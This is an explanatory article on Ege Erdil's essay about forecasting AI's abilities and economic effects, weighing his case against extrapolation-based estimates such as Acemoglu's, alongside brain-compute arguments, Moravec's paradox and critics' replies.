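# Ege Erdil's essay "What AI can currently do is not the story"

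## What the essay claims and which forecasts it disputes

*What AI can currently do is not the story*, by Ege Erdil, is a short essay on how to forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do and what that will mean for the economy. Erdil published it on March 7, 2025, while he was a researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. It appeared in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch's weekly newsletter of short, opinionated posts, whose views Epoch does not necessarily endorse.

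Six weeks later Erdil had a commercial stake in the expectation that AI will learn work it cannot yet do. On April 17, 2025, he and two colleagues from Epoch announced Mechanize, a startup that aims at the "full automation of the economy". *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) puts the market at roughly $60 trillion a year, the total that the world's workers earn. By mid-2026 Mechanize was selling simulated workplaces to AI laboratories. In these, a model attempts a job such as debugging an application, and the grade it receives is used to train it. The company was focusing on software engineering, with the long-term goal of automating all valuable work. The launch angered some people who worry about powerful AI. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor, and that some users of X questioned Epoch's integrity.

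### Two ways of forecasting

Erdil contrasts two methods of forecasting what AI will be able to do. The first extrapolates from what AI has been able to do and how fast that has changed. The second estimates from first principles, starting from the task itself: how much computation the human brain uses for it, how much training data exists, and how much it costs to give a learning system feedback on its attempts. According to Erdil, economists tend to prefer the first method, while AI researchers and futurists have often used the second.

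Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable guide to the rate of progress on tasks that AI already performs with some minimal competence, but that first-principles estimates are much better for tasks it performs very poorly or not at all. He also thinks most of AI's future economic gains will come from tasks it cannot yet perform. If he is right, forecasters who only extrapolate will miss most of those gains and badly underestimate AI's eventual effect. He intends this argument for forecasts that look more than a few years ahead.

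Erdil argues that a system that fails nearly every item on a test gives forecasters no trend to extrapolate. A straight line through scores close to zero reaches the top decades or even centuries from now, but benchmark scores have repeatedly departed from straight lines. Forecasters who try to allow for new abilities have a milder version of the same problem, because they tend to imagine abilities close to the present ones.

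Among living forecasters, Erdil mainly disputes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than one percent to output over ten years. Estimates of this kind start from exposed tasks, which are work tasks that AI could perform or substantially speed up, whether or not using it would be profitable. They produce a figure for total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital and can rise by a different amount from gross domestic product (GDP). Erdil objects that if the list of exposed tasks is based on today's AI, the result describes only an economy with better versions of today's AI.

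In a companion article, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's value will come from automating labor broadly, not from automating research. This is separate from the essay's claim about extrapolation, and a reader can accept either claim without the other. If the new abilities turned out to matter mostly for research, extrapolation would still have missed them, but the companion article would be wrong.

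### The forecasts Erdil disputes

The earliest case is Robin Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate*, from 2012. Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, had just been back to a conference in his old field. He guessed that over the previous twenty years, the areas he knew best had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few veterans at the conference roughly agreed. At a constant pace, 10 percent in twenty years leaves another 180 years, and 5 percent leaves 380. Hanson concluded more loosely that it would take at least a century, and maybe a great many centuries.

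Nothing can strictly refute that date until human-level AI arrives. But the calculation behind it divides the remaining distance by the average speed, which leaves out any acceleration, and Hanson's own later notes cast doubt on the assumption of a constant pace. He kept adding experts' answers until 2017. Claire Cardie thought natural language processing had come 20 percent of the way. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human ability twenty years before. Aaron Dollar put robotic grasping at less than 1 percent, but saw noticeable acceleration. In 2016 Henry Kautz reported 10 percent for language, with a noticeable acceleration over the previous five years, and the large advance then came in language.

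Critics had also doubted Hanson's sample before anyone knew the outcome. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that experts who named a date directly said thirty or forty years, which does not fit with the estimate by Hanson's respondents of 5 or 10 percent of the distance every two decades. One possible explanation was that Hanson had happened upon slow subfields or researchers who are hard to impress. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, made a similar complaint in 2016, describing the respondents as people Hanson "happened to ask". When the research group AI Impacts asked a larger group similar questions that year, 67 percent said progress was accelerating, against 44 percent of Hanson's respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*. Extrapolating from the larger group's answers in the same way gave much shorter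 timelines. So a good part of Hanson's very long estimate came from whom he asked, which makes the case weaker evidence against extrapolation itself.

The second and more famous case is Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk from computerization. Erdil quotes a passage in which they argue that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for each contingency, so computers do best where someone can specify the problem and measure success. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, overturned this view. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, now perform many tasks using internal computations that nobody wrote down as rules or even understands.

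This is not quite a fair summary of the paper. The passage opens a section in which Frey and Osborne go on to say that machine learning was already moving beyond rule-based work. They thought engineers could already automate almost any task outside a few bottlenecks, given enough data. They even expected algorithms to learn programming from large databases of code and eventually improve on human programmers.

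What they got wrong was the bottlenecks. They named perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence, and expected work that depended on these to stay with people for another decade or two. Their model of the economy shows how much rides on the choice:

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β

Here Q is output, L_S is labor on tasks open to computerization, C is computer capital, L_NS is labor on the tasks behind the bottlenecks, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of L_NS. Because C is added to L_S, computers can replace that labor completely, but nothing in the formula replaces L_NS. Reclassifying a task from one kind of labor to the other therefore reverses the forecast for the people who do it.

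Erdil's criticism does apply here, although he directs it at a different page. Frey and Osborne thought creativity was hard to automate mainly because people can't state their creative values clearly enough to encode them in a program. They thought conversation was hard because someone would have to give the machine common sense, much of which is difficult to articulate. In both cases they return to the old premise that a human must spell out the problem. Language models avoided that requirement by learning from examples and human feedback.

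In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024), a sequel to their 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne partly conceded that they had underestimated the near-term scope of automation. They had rated journalists, scientists and software engineers as low-risk, but now accepted that AI could take over many online social interactions and creative work that recombines existing ideas. They still saw bottlenecks to automating relationships built in person, conceptual leaps and work in messy physical settings. They also argued that current language models might already be close to their upper bound, since training data could not grow by many more orders of magnitude and models would keep making things up without further innovation.

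That was again an extrapolation from the tools of 2023, and it missed a route to improvement. Developers found that models did far better at mathematics when they could use more computation to work out an answer, a jump that Erdil plots in his essay. The authors had stronger grounds for their caution about physical work. They appealed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers often find it easy to do reasoning tasks that are hard for people, but find perception and movement hard.

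Frey and Osborne also point out that electric light put lamplighters out of work. Engineers changed the street lamps and didn't have to build a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost. A forecaster who goes through the old job task by task will miss this kind of change, whether the yardstick is current AI or the human brain.

Erdil's third example is a table from *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016), which Andrew Ng, then head of AI at the Chinese company Baidu, published in the *Harvard Business Review*. Ng told executives that almost all recent progress came from supervised learning, in which software learns from many labeled examples to turn an input into a simple response, such as a recording into a transcript. As Erdil observes, the table doesn't include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics,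 which were all prominent abilities of AI by 2025.

But the table described what AI could do in 2016, as the title of Ng's article makes clear, so it is not a failed prediction. The article's one forecast is a rule of thumb: if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. The rule does not imply that longer tasks are out of reach. Ng saw no clear path to higher levels of intelligence, but he allowed that a breakthrough might come. The table shows how little evidence anyone extrapolating in 2016 had, which is roughly how Erdil uses it.

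The last case is the 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. They described AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, which they defined as using information you have to fill in information you lack. They advised businesses to look for their prediction problems, and expected data and human judgment to matter more as that cost fell. Erdil thinks they were projecting forward the supervised learning that dominated from 2012 to 2019, and that the switch to unsupervised learning (training without human labels) and generative AI then overturned that projection.

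In a published extract, Gans, Goldfarb and Agrawal write of the "current generation of AI", which leaves some room for later systems to differ. Goldfarb has since discussed what the book got wrong in *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, an episode of Justified Posteriors, a podcast about the economics of AI. He had not anticipated how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems, and had not really been thinking about large language models. He still holds that the underlying technology is computational statistics, but he regrets the book's emphasis. The book also argued that people find unplanned uses for something once it is cheap, and he now thinks that may have been its biggest idea. The White House's *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also keeps the prediction framing, treating the output of some generative systems as predictions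 added together.

The framing still describes language models accurately, since they work by predicting the next word, but it was about as poor a forecasting tool as Erdil says. It did not help its own inventors foresee chatbots, so it is not much use to someone planning ten years ahead.

Part of Goldfarb's answer fits Erdil's argument less well. Many of the book's examples of disruption came from driving and radiology, where change came more slowly than the authors expected. Frey and Osborne had likewise written in 2013 that truck driving would soon be automated. These forecasters underestimated progress on language, where AI could do little, and overestimated it on driving, where AI already looked competent. Erdil, however, trusts extrapolation more on tasks that AI already seems to do competently.

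### How far the cases carry

Erdil picked his cases knowing how things turned out. Nearly everyone in the 2010s failed to foresee large language models, so forecasts that missed them are easy to find. To show that first-principles estimates do better, one would need to compare the hits and misses of both methods on the same tasks, using forecasts made at about the same time. Erdil offers no such record for his preferred method.

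Erdil gives one famous example, a 1999 forecast by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil put the brain's computing power at about 10^16 operations per second. (This is now usually measured in FLOP/s, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer.) He combined this estimate with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. It is too early to test that forecast or Erdil's own calculation from the brain, which gives at least a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030.

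Kurzweil's forecast is also an unusual example of the method, because it combines a first-principles estimate for the brain with an extrapolation of Moore's law. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide on forecasting AI, gives the standard reason for distrusting such dates, which is that AI also needs software, and software appears to be the bottleneck. The roboticist Hans Moravec also based AI forecasts on hardware growth. Critics have counted several of those forecasts as misses, and a fair record of the method would have to include them.

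A second gap is that the cases concern AI's abilities, while the thesis is about economic gains. Forecasters failed to foresee programs that write code, but that does not show how much those programs will add to output. Goldfarb, quoted by the Rotman School of Management, says that AI has so far been an expense for most companies because they do what they always did and try to do it a little better. Erdil's premise that most gains will come from tasks AI cannot yet do may well be right, but it needs an argument about the economy.

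There is no known published reply that names the essay. The relevant criticisms address its premises or Erdil's related articles. One rival premise appears in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul. The keynote recommends thinking of AI as a normal technology unless and until some discontinuity arrives, for instance through AI that recursively improves itself. Erdil starts from the opposite default and expects many discontinuities within a decade. But the two use "discontinuity" somewhat differently. Erdil's example is AI's sudden improvement in mathematics, which did not require AI to improve itself, and jumps of that size could continue without ever meeting the keynote's condition.

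## Estimating growth from tasks AI can already do

Erdil mainly disputes a forecast by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the 2024 Nobel memorial prize in economics. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu set out to check claims of very large gains, such as a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would raise global GDP by 7 percent. He treats the economy as a list of tasks, each done by workers or by machines, and estimates how much cheaper AI will make them over ten years.

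### Acemoglu's calculation

To get from cheaper tasks to growth, Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, an economic result about how savings in one part of the economy add up:

Rise in TFP = share of GDP from affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

By Acemoglu's numbers, $4.60 of every $100 in production costs goes on tasks that AI makes 14.4 percent cheaper. The saving is 66 cents, or 0.66 percent of the total, which is his upper estimate for the rise in TFP over a decade.

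The $4.60 comes from multiplying two estimates. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had human experts and the language model GPT-4 rate how well occupations matched the abilities of language models and software built on them. Acemoglu took ratings from this research, weighted each occupation by its wages, and concluded that 20 percent of US labor tasks were exposed to AI. But using AI on an exposed task may cost more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that only 23 percent of tasks exposed to computer vision (software that interprets images) were worth automating. Acemoglu applied that figure to all exposed tasks, and 23 percent of 20 percent is 4.6 percent.

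He based the cost saving on two early studies of workers using generative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer service agents with an AI assistant completed 14 percent more work, and Noy and Zhang found that people with ChatGPT did basic professional writing 40 percent faster. The average of the two is 27 percent. Labor makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so a 27 percent saving on labor lowers their total cost by 14.4 percent.

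The 23 percent figure looks like the weakest input because it comes from computer vision, not language models. A company often has to adapt a vision system to one job, whereas one language model can serve many, so the share worth automating may well be higher.

Acemoglu estimates GDP separately. When production becomes more efficient, businesses invest more, and the added capital raises output further. Including this effect, he expects AI to add 0.93 to 1.16 percent to GDP over ten years. If investment responds as strongly as it did to earlier automation, the upper bound is around 1.4 to 1.56 percent. He warns that the extra GDP doesn't by itself make people better off, because they pay for the investment by consuming less.

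### Erdil's objection in numbers

Erdil rounds the inputs to a labor saving of 30 percent and a labor share of half, which gives an overall saving of 15 percent. If a task that used to cost a dollar now costs 85 cents, a dollar buys 1/0.85, or 1.176, times as much of it. He therefore multiplies the 4.6 percent of affected tasks by 17.6 percent, the rise in output per dollar, and gets about 0.8 percent. Acemoglu multiplies by the fall in cost instead. That method would give 0.69 percent with Erdil's rounded inputs, so this step explains most of the difference between their results, though the choice hardly matters when savings are this small.

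Erdil also writes that Acemoglu expects economic output to rise by 0.7 percent, but that is Acemoglu's estimate for TFP. It was 0.71 percent in the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and 0.66 percent in the published paper. His GDP estimate is higher. The error makes Acemoglu look slightly more pessimistic than he is, but it doesn't weaken Erdil's argument.

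Erdil accepts the result as a reasonable estimate for improved large language models, which he calls "LLMs, but better". But he objects to the inputs, because a list of tasks exposed to language models leaves out most of what he expects AI to learn within ten years.

If AI affected half of all tasks and the saving stayed at 14.4 percent, the formula would give a TFP rise of 7.2 percent, about eleven times Acemoglu's estimate. If AI affected every task at the same saving, the rise would be 14.4 percent. The largest effects that people forecast therefore require bigger savings on each task or much more capital, not just more affected tasks.

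The savings could be larger, since the 27 percent comes from people who were still doing the work with AI's help. If AI did the work alone at almost no cost, the saving would approach the whole labor share. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison of such estimates, lists that share as 53.5 percent in Acemoglu's calculation. A saving of that size on half of all tasks would give a gain of 26.8 percent.

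That last number is unreliable because the rule works well only for small changes. It assumes that each task keeps its original share of costs, but large savings change those shares. If the cost of everything halved, the rule would give a gain of 50 percent, but the same resources would produce twice as much, a gain of 100 percent. The rule can also overestimate the gain. If a task becomes very cheap and people don't want much more of it, its share of spending shrinks and further savings on it add little. The rule can show how sensitive Acemoglu's result is to its inputs, but it is poor at forecasting broad automation, in which AI does a large share of the tasks across the whole economy.

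Other economists have put different numbers into the same rule. According to the MIT Stone Center, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assumed in 2024 that 60 percent of tasks were exposed to AI, that half of those were worth automating and that labor savings would average 40 percent. They got a TFP gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, ten times Acemoglu's. Each of their inputs is at most about three times his, but the rule multiplies the inputs together.

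*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, goes further, with an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year. Yet the Stone Center lists a TFP gain of only 13.4 percent over six years for that scenario. One year of GDP growth at that rate would exceed the whole TFP gain, so much of the growth would have to come from other sources, such as reinvesting output in more capital.

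### What Acemoglu allows for

Erdil's description of the inputs is a little unfair. Acemoglu explains in a footnote that the exposure estimates are based on anticipated improvements in several technologies, including computer vision and software that builds on language models, so they were never limited to what AI could do in 2023. Still, better software around a language model is close to what Erdil means by "LLMs, but better". Eloundou and colleagues did not intend their ratings as a forecast, and they explicitly declined to predict when such systems would be developed or adopted, but Acemoglu used the ratings to make a ten-year forecast.

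Acemoglu also gives a reason to expect less from the tasks that AI has yet to master. He distinguishes between tasks that are easy and hard to learn. In hard tasks, the right decision depends heavily on context and there is no objective measure of success. An AI system mostly has to imitate people on these tasks, and he expects it to save about a quarter as much as on easy ones. He estimates that at most 73 percent of exposed tasks are easy. The average saving then falls to 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25, or about 80 percent, of the original saving, and the TFP gain falls from 0.66 to 0.53 percent. Acemoglu calls these assumptions speculative.

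In this part of his case, Acemoglu judges tasks by the feedback they offer a learning system rather than by extrapolating. That feedback is one of the things Erdil wants forecasters to look at. They use similar evidence here but disagree about how long the obstacle will last.

Acemoglu's third judgment was that AI was unlikely to transform scientific research within ten years, so he left that possibility out of his estimate. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make this judgment look riskier than it did in 2024, although a proof does not in itself make the economy more productive.

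Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate since. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he expected a TFP gain of about 0.55 percent over the next decade, with about 5 percent of tasks profitably automated and GDP 1 to 1.5 percent higher. He said that huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that can do essentially all the tasks people can. He doubted that it was near, because current models cannot sense the mood in a room or connect ideas from distant fields. In an October debate on social media, collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he granted that current models have "impressive capabilities" but suspected that AI laboratories were producing a "distorted intelligence" that would break down more often as people demanded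 more of it.

Erdil accepts that AI resembling today's would add roughly Acemoglu's figure, and Acemoglu accepts that AI close to human generality could add far more. So they disagree mainly about which abilities AI will have by the mid-2030s, and applying the formula more carefully won't settle that.

However, Acemoglu's choice between modest gains and AGI leaves out many possibilities in between. AI that affected half of all tasks, with savings no larger than in the early studies, would fall well short of AGI but still raise TFP by more than ten times his estimate.

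### Missing gains and slow adoption

Even with the right list of tasks, the rule covers only some of the ways AI could raise productivity. The four that Acemoglu names are taking over tasks from workers, helping workers with the tasks they keep, improving tasks that machines already do, and creating new tasks. His estimate includes only the first two.

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, thinks this leaves out the most important gains. Acemoglu sets aside improvements to already automated work because, he argues, generative AI affects different tasks from those that earlier machines took over. Tabarrok replies that the technology behind language models is already helping to train robots, drive cars and detect credit card fraud. He adds that electricity, machine tools and cheap steel brought very fast growth largely by improving already mechanized processes. He also complains that Acemoglu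 acknowledges the potential of new tasks but quantifies only harmful ones, such as manipulative advertising, using evidence from social media.

Tabarrok is right that "no more than 0.66 percent" is a ceiling only for the gains Acemoglu counted, but he doesn't estimate how much higher the ceiling should be. Some later evidence supports him. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found that the gains appeared to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. A formula built on cost savings would miss much of that. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that AI would help workers most by making new tasks possible, so his main disagreement with Tabarrok may be over whether companies will build that kind of AI.

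A September 2025 study from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, fills another gap by accounting for the timing of adoption. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon keeps Acemoglu's rule but multiplies the result by the share of worthwhile tasks for which businesses have already adopted AI. He bases the timeline on earlier technologies such as personal computers and cloud computing. Typically, 40 to 50 percent of workers were using a new technology ten years after it reached the mass market.

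Arnon also puts exposure at 40 percent, twice Acemoglu's figure, although both use the same ratings. The raters had sorted tasks into five bands by how much of each task AI could do. The middle band, 50 to 90 percent, had a score of 0.5. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read that score as 50 percent and dropped the whole band, because he counted only tasks that AI could do more than half of. Arnon also gives more weight than Acemoglu to the next band up, 90 to 99 percent. If he is right on both points, the two corrections would double Acemoglu's estimate to about 1.3 percent, without any new assumption about future AI.

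Arnon keeps the 23 percent figure for tasks worth automating and assumes that labor savings start at 25 percent and grow to 40 percent over the coming decades. He projects that AI will raise both TFP and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades, because businesses run out of tasks to hand over to AI.

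Erdil would object to that fading. Arnon accounts for AI getting better at the tasks it can already do and for faster growth in the industries that use it most, but not for AI learning tasks that raters in 2023 judged it unable to do. He acknowledges that he also leaves out new products, new kinds of work and AI's effects on innovation.

### The evidence by December 2026

The largest measured effect of AI on the US economy so far comes from building data centers, which is not what Acemoglu was forecasting. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. He found that construction and equipment raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the rise in the stock market brings the effect to about 0.6 percent.

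That is close to Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, but Furman's number measures extra spending, while Acemoglu's measures a lasting gain in what the economy can produce from the same resources. Furman calculates that the extra spending would roughly reverse if the building boom and the stock market gains ended. He thinks a lasting gain in productivity is beginning, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

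Output per worker has been growing faster, and economists disagree about why. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) find that it has risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, but that a few industries account for most of the gain and AI adoption explains little of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board also attribute the pickup to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, though they think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects later. By contrast, aleximas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed position in March 2026 after revised statistics seemed to show the first gains from AI.

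More firms are using AI, but their use is often light. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, cites a Census Bureau figure showing that about 18 percent of firms used AI at the end of 2025, and in December 2026 Fortune reported that the share had reached a quarter. Surveys of executives produce much higher numbers. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes one across four countries in which 69 percent of businesses said they used AI. A firm can count as a user in any of these surveys without changing much about how it works.

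Recent productivity data can't settle a ten-year forecast. Acemoglu's estimate is less than 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is smaller than ordinary revisions to the statistics. In February 2026, US statisticians cut their count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 (Fortune, 2026). With roughly 160 million jobs in the US, that correction alone raises measured output per job by about a quarter of a percent, nearly four times the annual effect Acemoglu expects. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson took the revision as a sign that AI's productivity gains had finally become visible. Torsten Slok, another economist, saw no trace of AI in the data and said there might or might not be a "J-curve", in which the gains appear only after a delay.

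Such delays have happened before. In the mid-1990s, the statistics did not yet show the productivity boom that came with the internet. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed think an AI boom might also "only become clear in retrospect" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Acemoglu's estimate covers the ten years to about 2034. If productivity growth sped up by a full percentage point and economists could trace most of that to AI, his estimate would be proven wrong well before then. Weak productivity figures in 2026 do much less to test Erdil's view, because he expects most of the gains to come from abilities that AI does not have yet.

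## Estimating when AI will do tasks it cannot yet do

When there is no AI trend to extrapolate, Erdil starts from the fact that the human brain can already do the task. A machine with the brain's resources and an equally good way of learning should be able to do whatever a brain can, so a forecaster can ask which of those resources AI developers still lack.

### What the brain shows

Erdil lists four things that together should be enough to build a neural network for any cognitive task that people can do:

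1. about 10^15 FLOP/s of computing power to run it;
2. about 10^24 FLOP of computation to train it;
3. as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime of learning;
4. a learning algorithm that is much smaller than 100 megabytes and takes much less than 10^45 FLOP to discover.

The first two numbers are based on a calculation in an earlier issue of the same newsletter, *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024). The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and Erdil counts each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation (FLOP). That makes 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s, about the raw speed of an H100, one of Nvidia's data-center chips. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by age 30, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s has performed 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP by then.

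Erdil estimates the size of the algorithm from the size of the genome. Storing the strengths of 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, but by his figure the human genome holds only about 400 megabytes. (Two bits for each of its 3 billion base pairs would make 750 megabytes, which hardly changes the argument.) The genome is therefore too small to specify what an adult brain knows. It can hold only the brain's general architecture, its way of learning and some basic instincts. So Erdil compares evolution to the researchers who design a neural network, and a human upbringing to the training run. The limit of 10^45 FLOP is an estimate, based on thermodynamics, of the maximum amount of useful computation that could have taken place over the whole course of evolution.

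According to Erdil, developers already have the computing power and data for most tasks. The largest training runs had passed 10^24 FLOP about two years before he wrote. Because the resulting systems still performed worse than people in many fields, he infers that their learning algorithms are worse than the brain's.

"Most tasks" allows exceptions, though. In the earlier article, Erdil says that good data is scarce for research and especially for senior management. Where that scarcity is the obstacle, a better algorithm would help only if it could learn from less data.

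### The odds by 2030

Nobody knows how much computation it will take to find an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes that the answer lies somewhere between what developers have already spent, which he puts at 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP, and evolution's 10^45. He spreads the odds evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold increase in computation has the same chance of being the one that turns up the algorithm. The probability of success by 2030 is then a simple ratio:

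Chance by 2030 = tenfold increases expected by 2030 ÷ tenfold increases between today's total and 10^45

Erdil expects the total to grow about a thousandfold, or three tenfold increases, by the end of the decade. Starting from 10^30, 15 tenfold increases remain, and 3/15 is 20 percent. He halves this to 10 percent because the model might be wrong. The first row below shows this calculation, and each of the other rows changes one input.

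| Already spent (FLOP) | Upper end (FLOP) | Growth by 2030 | Chance | After halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^45 | 1,000-fold | 20% | 10% |
| 10^26 | 10^45 | 1,000-fold | 16% | 8% |
| 10^30 | 10^40 | 1,000-fold | 30% | 15% |
| 10^30 | 10^45 | 100-fold | 13% | 7% |
| 10^30 | 10^45 | 10,000-fold | 27% | 13% |

Erdil gets 20 percent by using the most favorable starting point in his range. But he also ends the range at 10^45 FLOP, which lowers the result, even though he says discovery should take "much less" than that.

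He also counts all the computation used for AI as part of the search. Much of it goes to serving customers or to training runs that follow a known method, and neither tests many new ways of learning. If only a thousandth of the total counted, the starting point would fall to 10^27, but the chance would fall only to 17 percent, provided that the computation used for the search grew as fast as the rest.

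The even spread matters far more, and no evidence requires it. If he had spread the odds evenly over the number of FLOP instead of its logarithm, the chance by 2030 would be about one in a trillion, because almost all numbers below 10^45 are close to 10^45. The logarithmic scale is the usual choice when a quantity could have almost any size, and it is much more sensible here. But a forecaster who thought researchers search far more cleverly than natural selection could reasonably put most of the weight at the low end and get a much higher chance. Someone who suspected that the brain's algorithm is an intricate patchwork could do the opposite.

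Erdil thinks the true probability is significantly above 10 percent, because developers can make up for a poor algorithm with more computation. Human brains had to run on little energy, and each had to learn separately within one lifetime. A company can train a model once, at far more than 10^24 FLOP, and spread the cost over every copy it runs. It can also use more computation on each answer. Erdil expects the first human-level systems to have worse algorithms than human brains but more computing power. He doesn't estimate how much this raises the probability.

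The brain shows that the tasks are possible with known amounts of hardware. The date comes from the assumed spread and from the thousandfold growth in computation, which is an extrapolation, much like Moore's law in Kurzweil's forecast. The 10 percent estimate is best read as an argument against ruling out human-level AI by 2030, and it is too imprecise to distinguish a 5 percent chance from a 40 percent chance.

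### Which tasks should come first

A single date for human-level AI is not much use for an economic forecast, which also depends on what AI learns to do before then. Erdil derives the order in which AI will learn tasks from Moravec's paradox, the observation that sight and movement are harder for machines than abstract thought. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec attributed this to evolution, because animals have been perfecting sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old".

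Erdil thinks a skill should be hard to reproduce if it is old and also made a large difference to survival and reproduction over that time, because only then did natural selection have both the time and the pressure to find very good algorithms for it. Perception and movement meet both conditions. He thinks age alone can't explain the difficulty, because basic communication is old too, and computers are far better than people at exchanging information. Communication mostly fails the second condition, since being good at it is of little use among animals that are bad at it.

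Erdil adds data as a separate factor. He expects AI to learn a task earlier if developers can train it on far more examples than a person ever sees, as they can with language.

He also offers a rough way to identify skills that evolution neglected, based on how much people differ in them. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another for genetic reasons, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's. A large gap between typical and outstanding performers with equal training suggests that AI will be able to do the task early.

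From this he drew up a list in December 2024. He expected AI to automate these kinds of work, in whole or in part, earlier than others:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and scientific research, including AI research;
- software engineering;
- novels, music and digital art, where it doesn't matter to the audience that the artist is human;
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely, although he expected managers to keep their posts and become more productive.

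Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come later because their work needs dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but their jobs don't depend on complex movement, so working in person doesn't by itself protect them from automation.

The list contradicts the exposure ratings behind Acemoglu's estimate on one important point. Eloundou and colleagues found that tasks requiring scientific skills were less exposed to language models, but Erdil thinks such skills make a task more exposed to AI in general, because humans have no highly efficient algorithms for scientific reasoning.

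### Narayanan's objections

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-writes the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, rejects the basis for such lists. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from January 2026, he points out that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of all tasks and plot how hard each is for people against how hard it is for AI. Researchers instead think of the tasks they find interesting. They ignore the thousands that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and those that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or deciphering lost scripts. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox is bound to appear true.

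This objection works well against the popular version, in which whatever people find hard is easy for AI. It is weaker against Erdil's argument, which covers only tasks that people can do and AI can't. That excludes hit songs and lost scripts, because no brain shows that they are possible, and tasks that are easy for both, because they are already automated. Nobody has tested Erdil's version either. Testing it would mean scoring many tasks for evolutionary age, selection pressure and available data, and comparing the scores with the order in which AI learned the tasks.

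Some known cases fit the theory badly. Software matched people at outlining objects in photographs in the 2010s, before any program could hold a fluent conversation, although sight is much older than language and natural selection has optimized it much more. Narayanan also notes that self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers. Erdil can answer that developers had plenty of images and driving data. But if he explains the late tasks by evolution and the exceptions by data, he can fit the theory to almost any order in which AI learns tasks, once that order is known.

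Narayanan's other main objection is that reasoning is hard for AI outside closed domains. The early reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only in small worlds with fixed rules, such as a table of blocks to stack. Narayanan suspects that reasoning depends on the older machinery of perception and common sense, rather than being a separate skill. AI may also lack verifiers, which are fast and reliable ways to check an answer. A chess program can play millions of games and learn from each result, but no one can grade millions of legal arguments to train a program to practice law.

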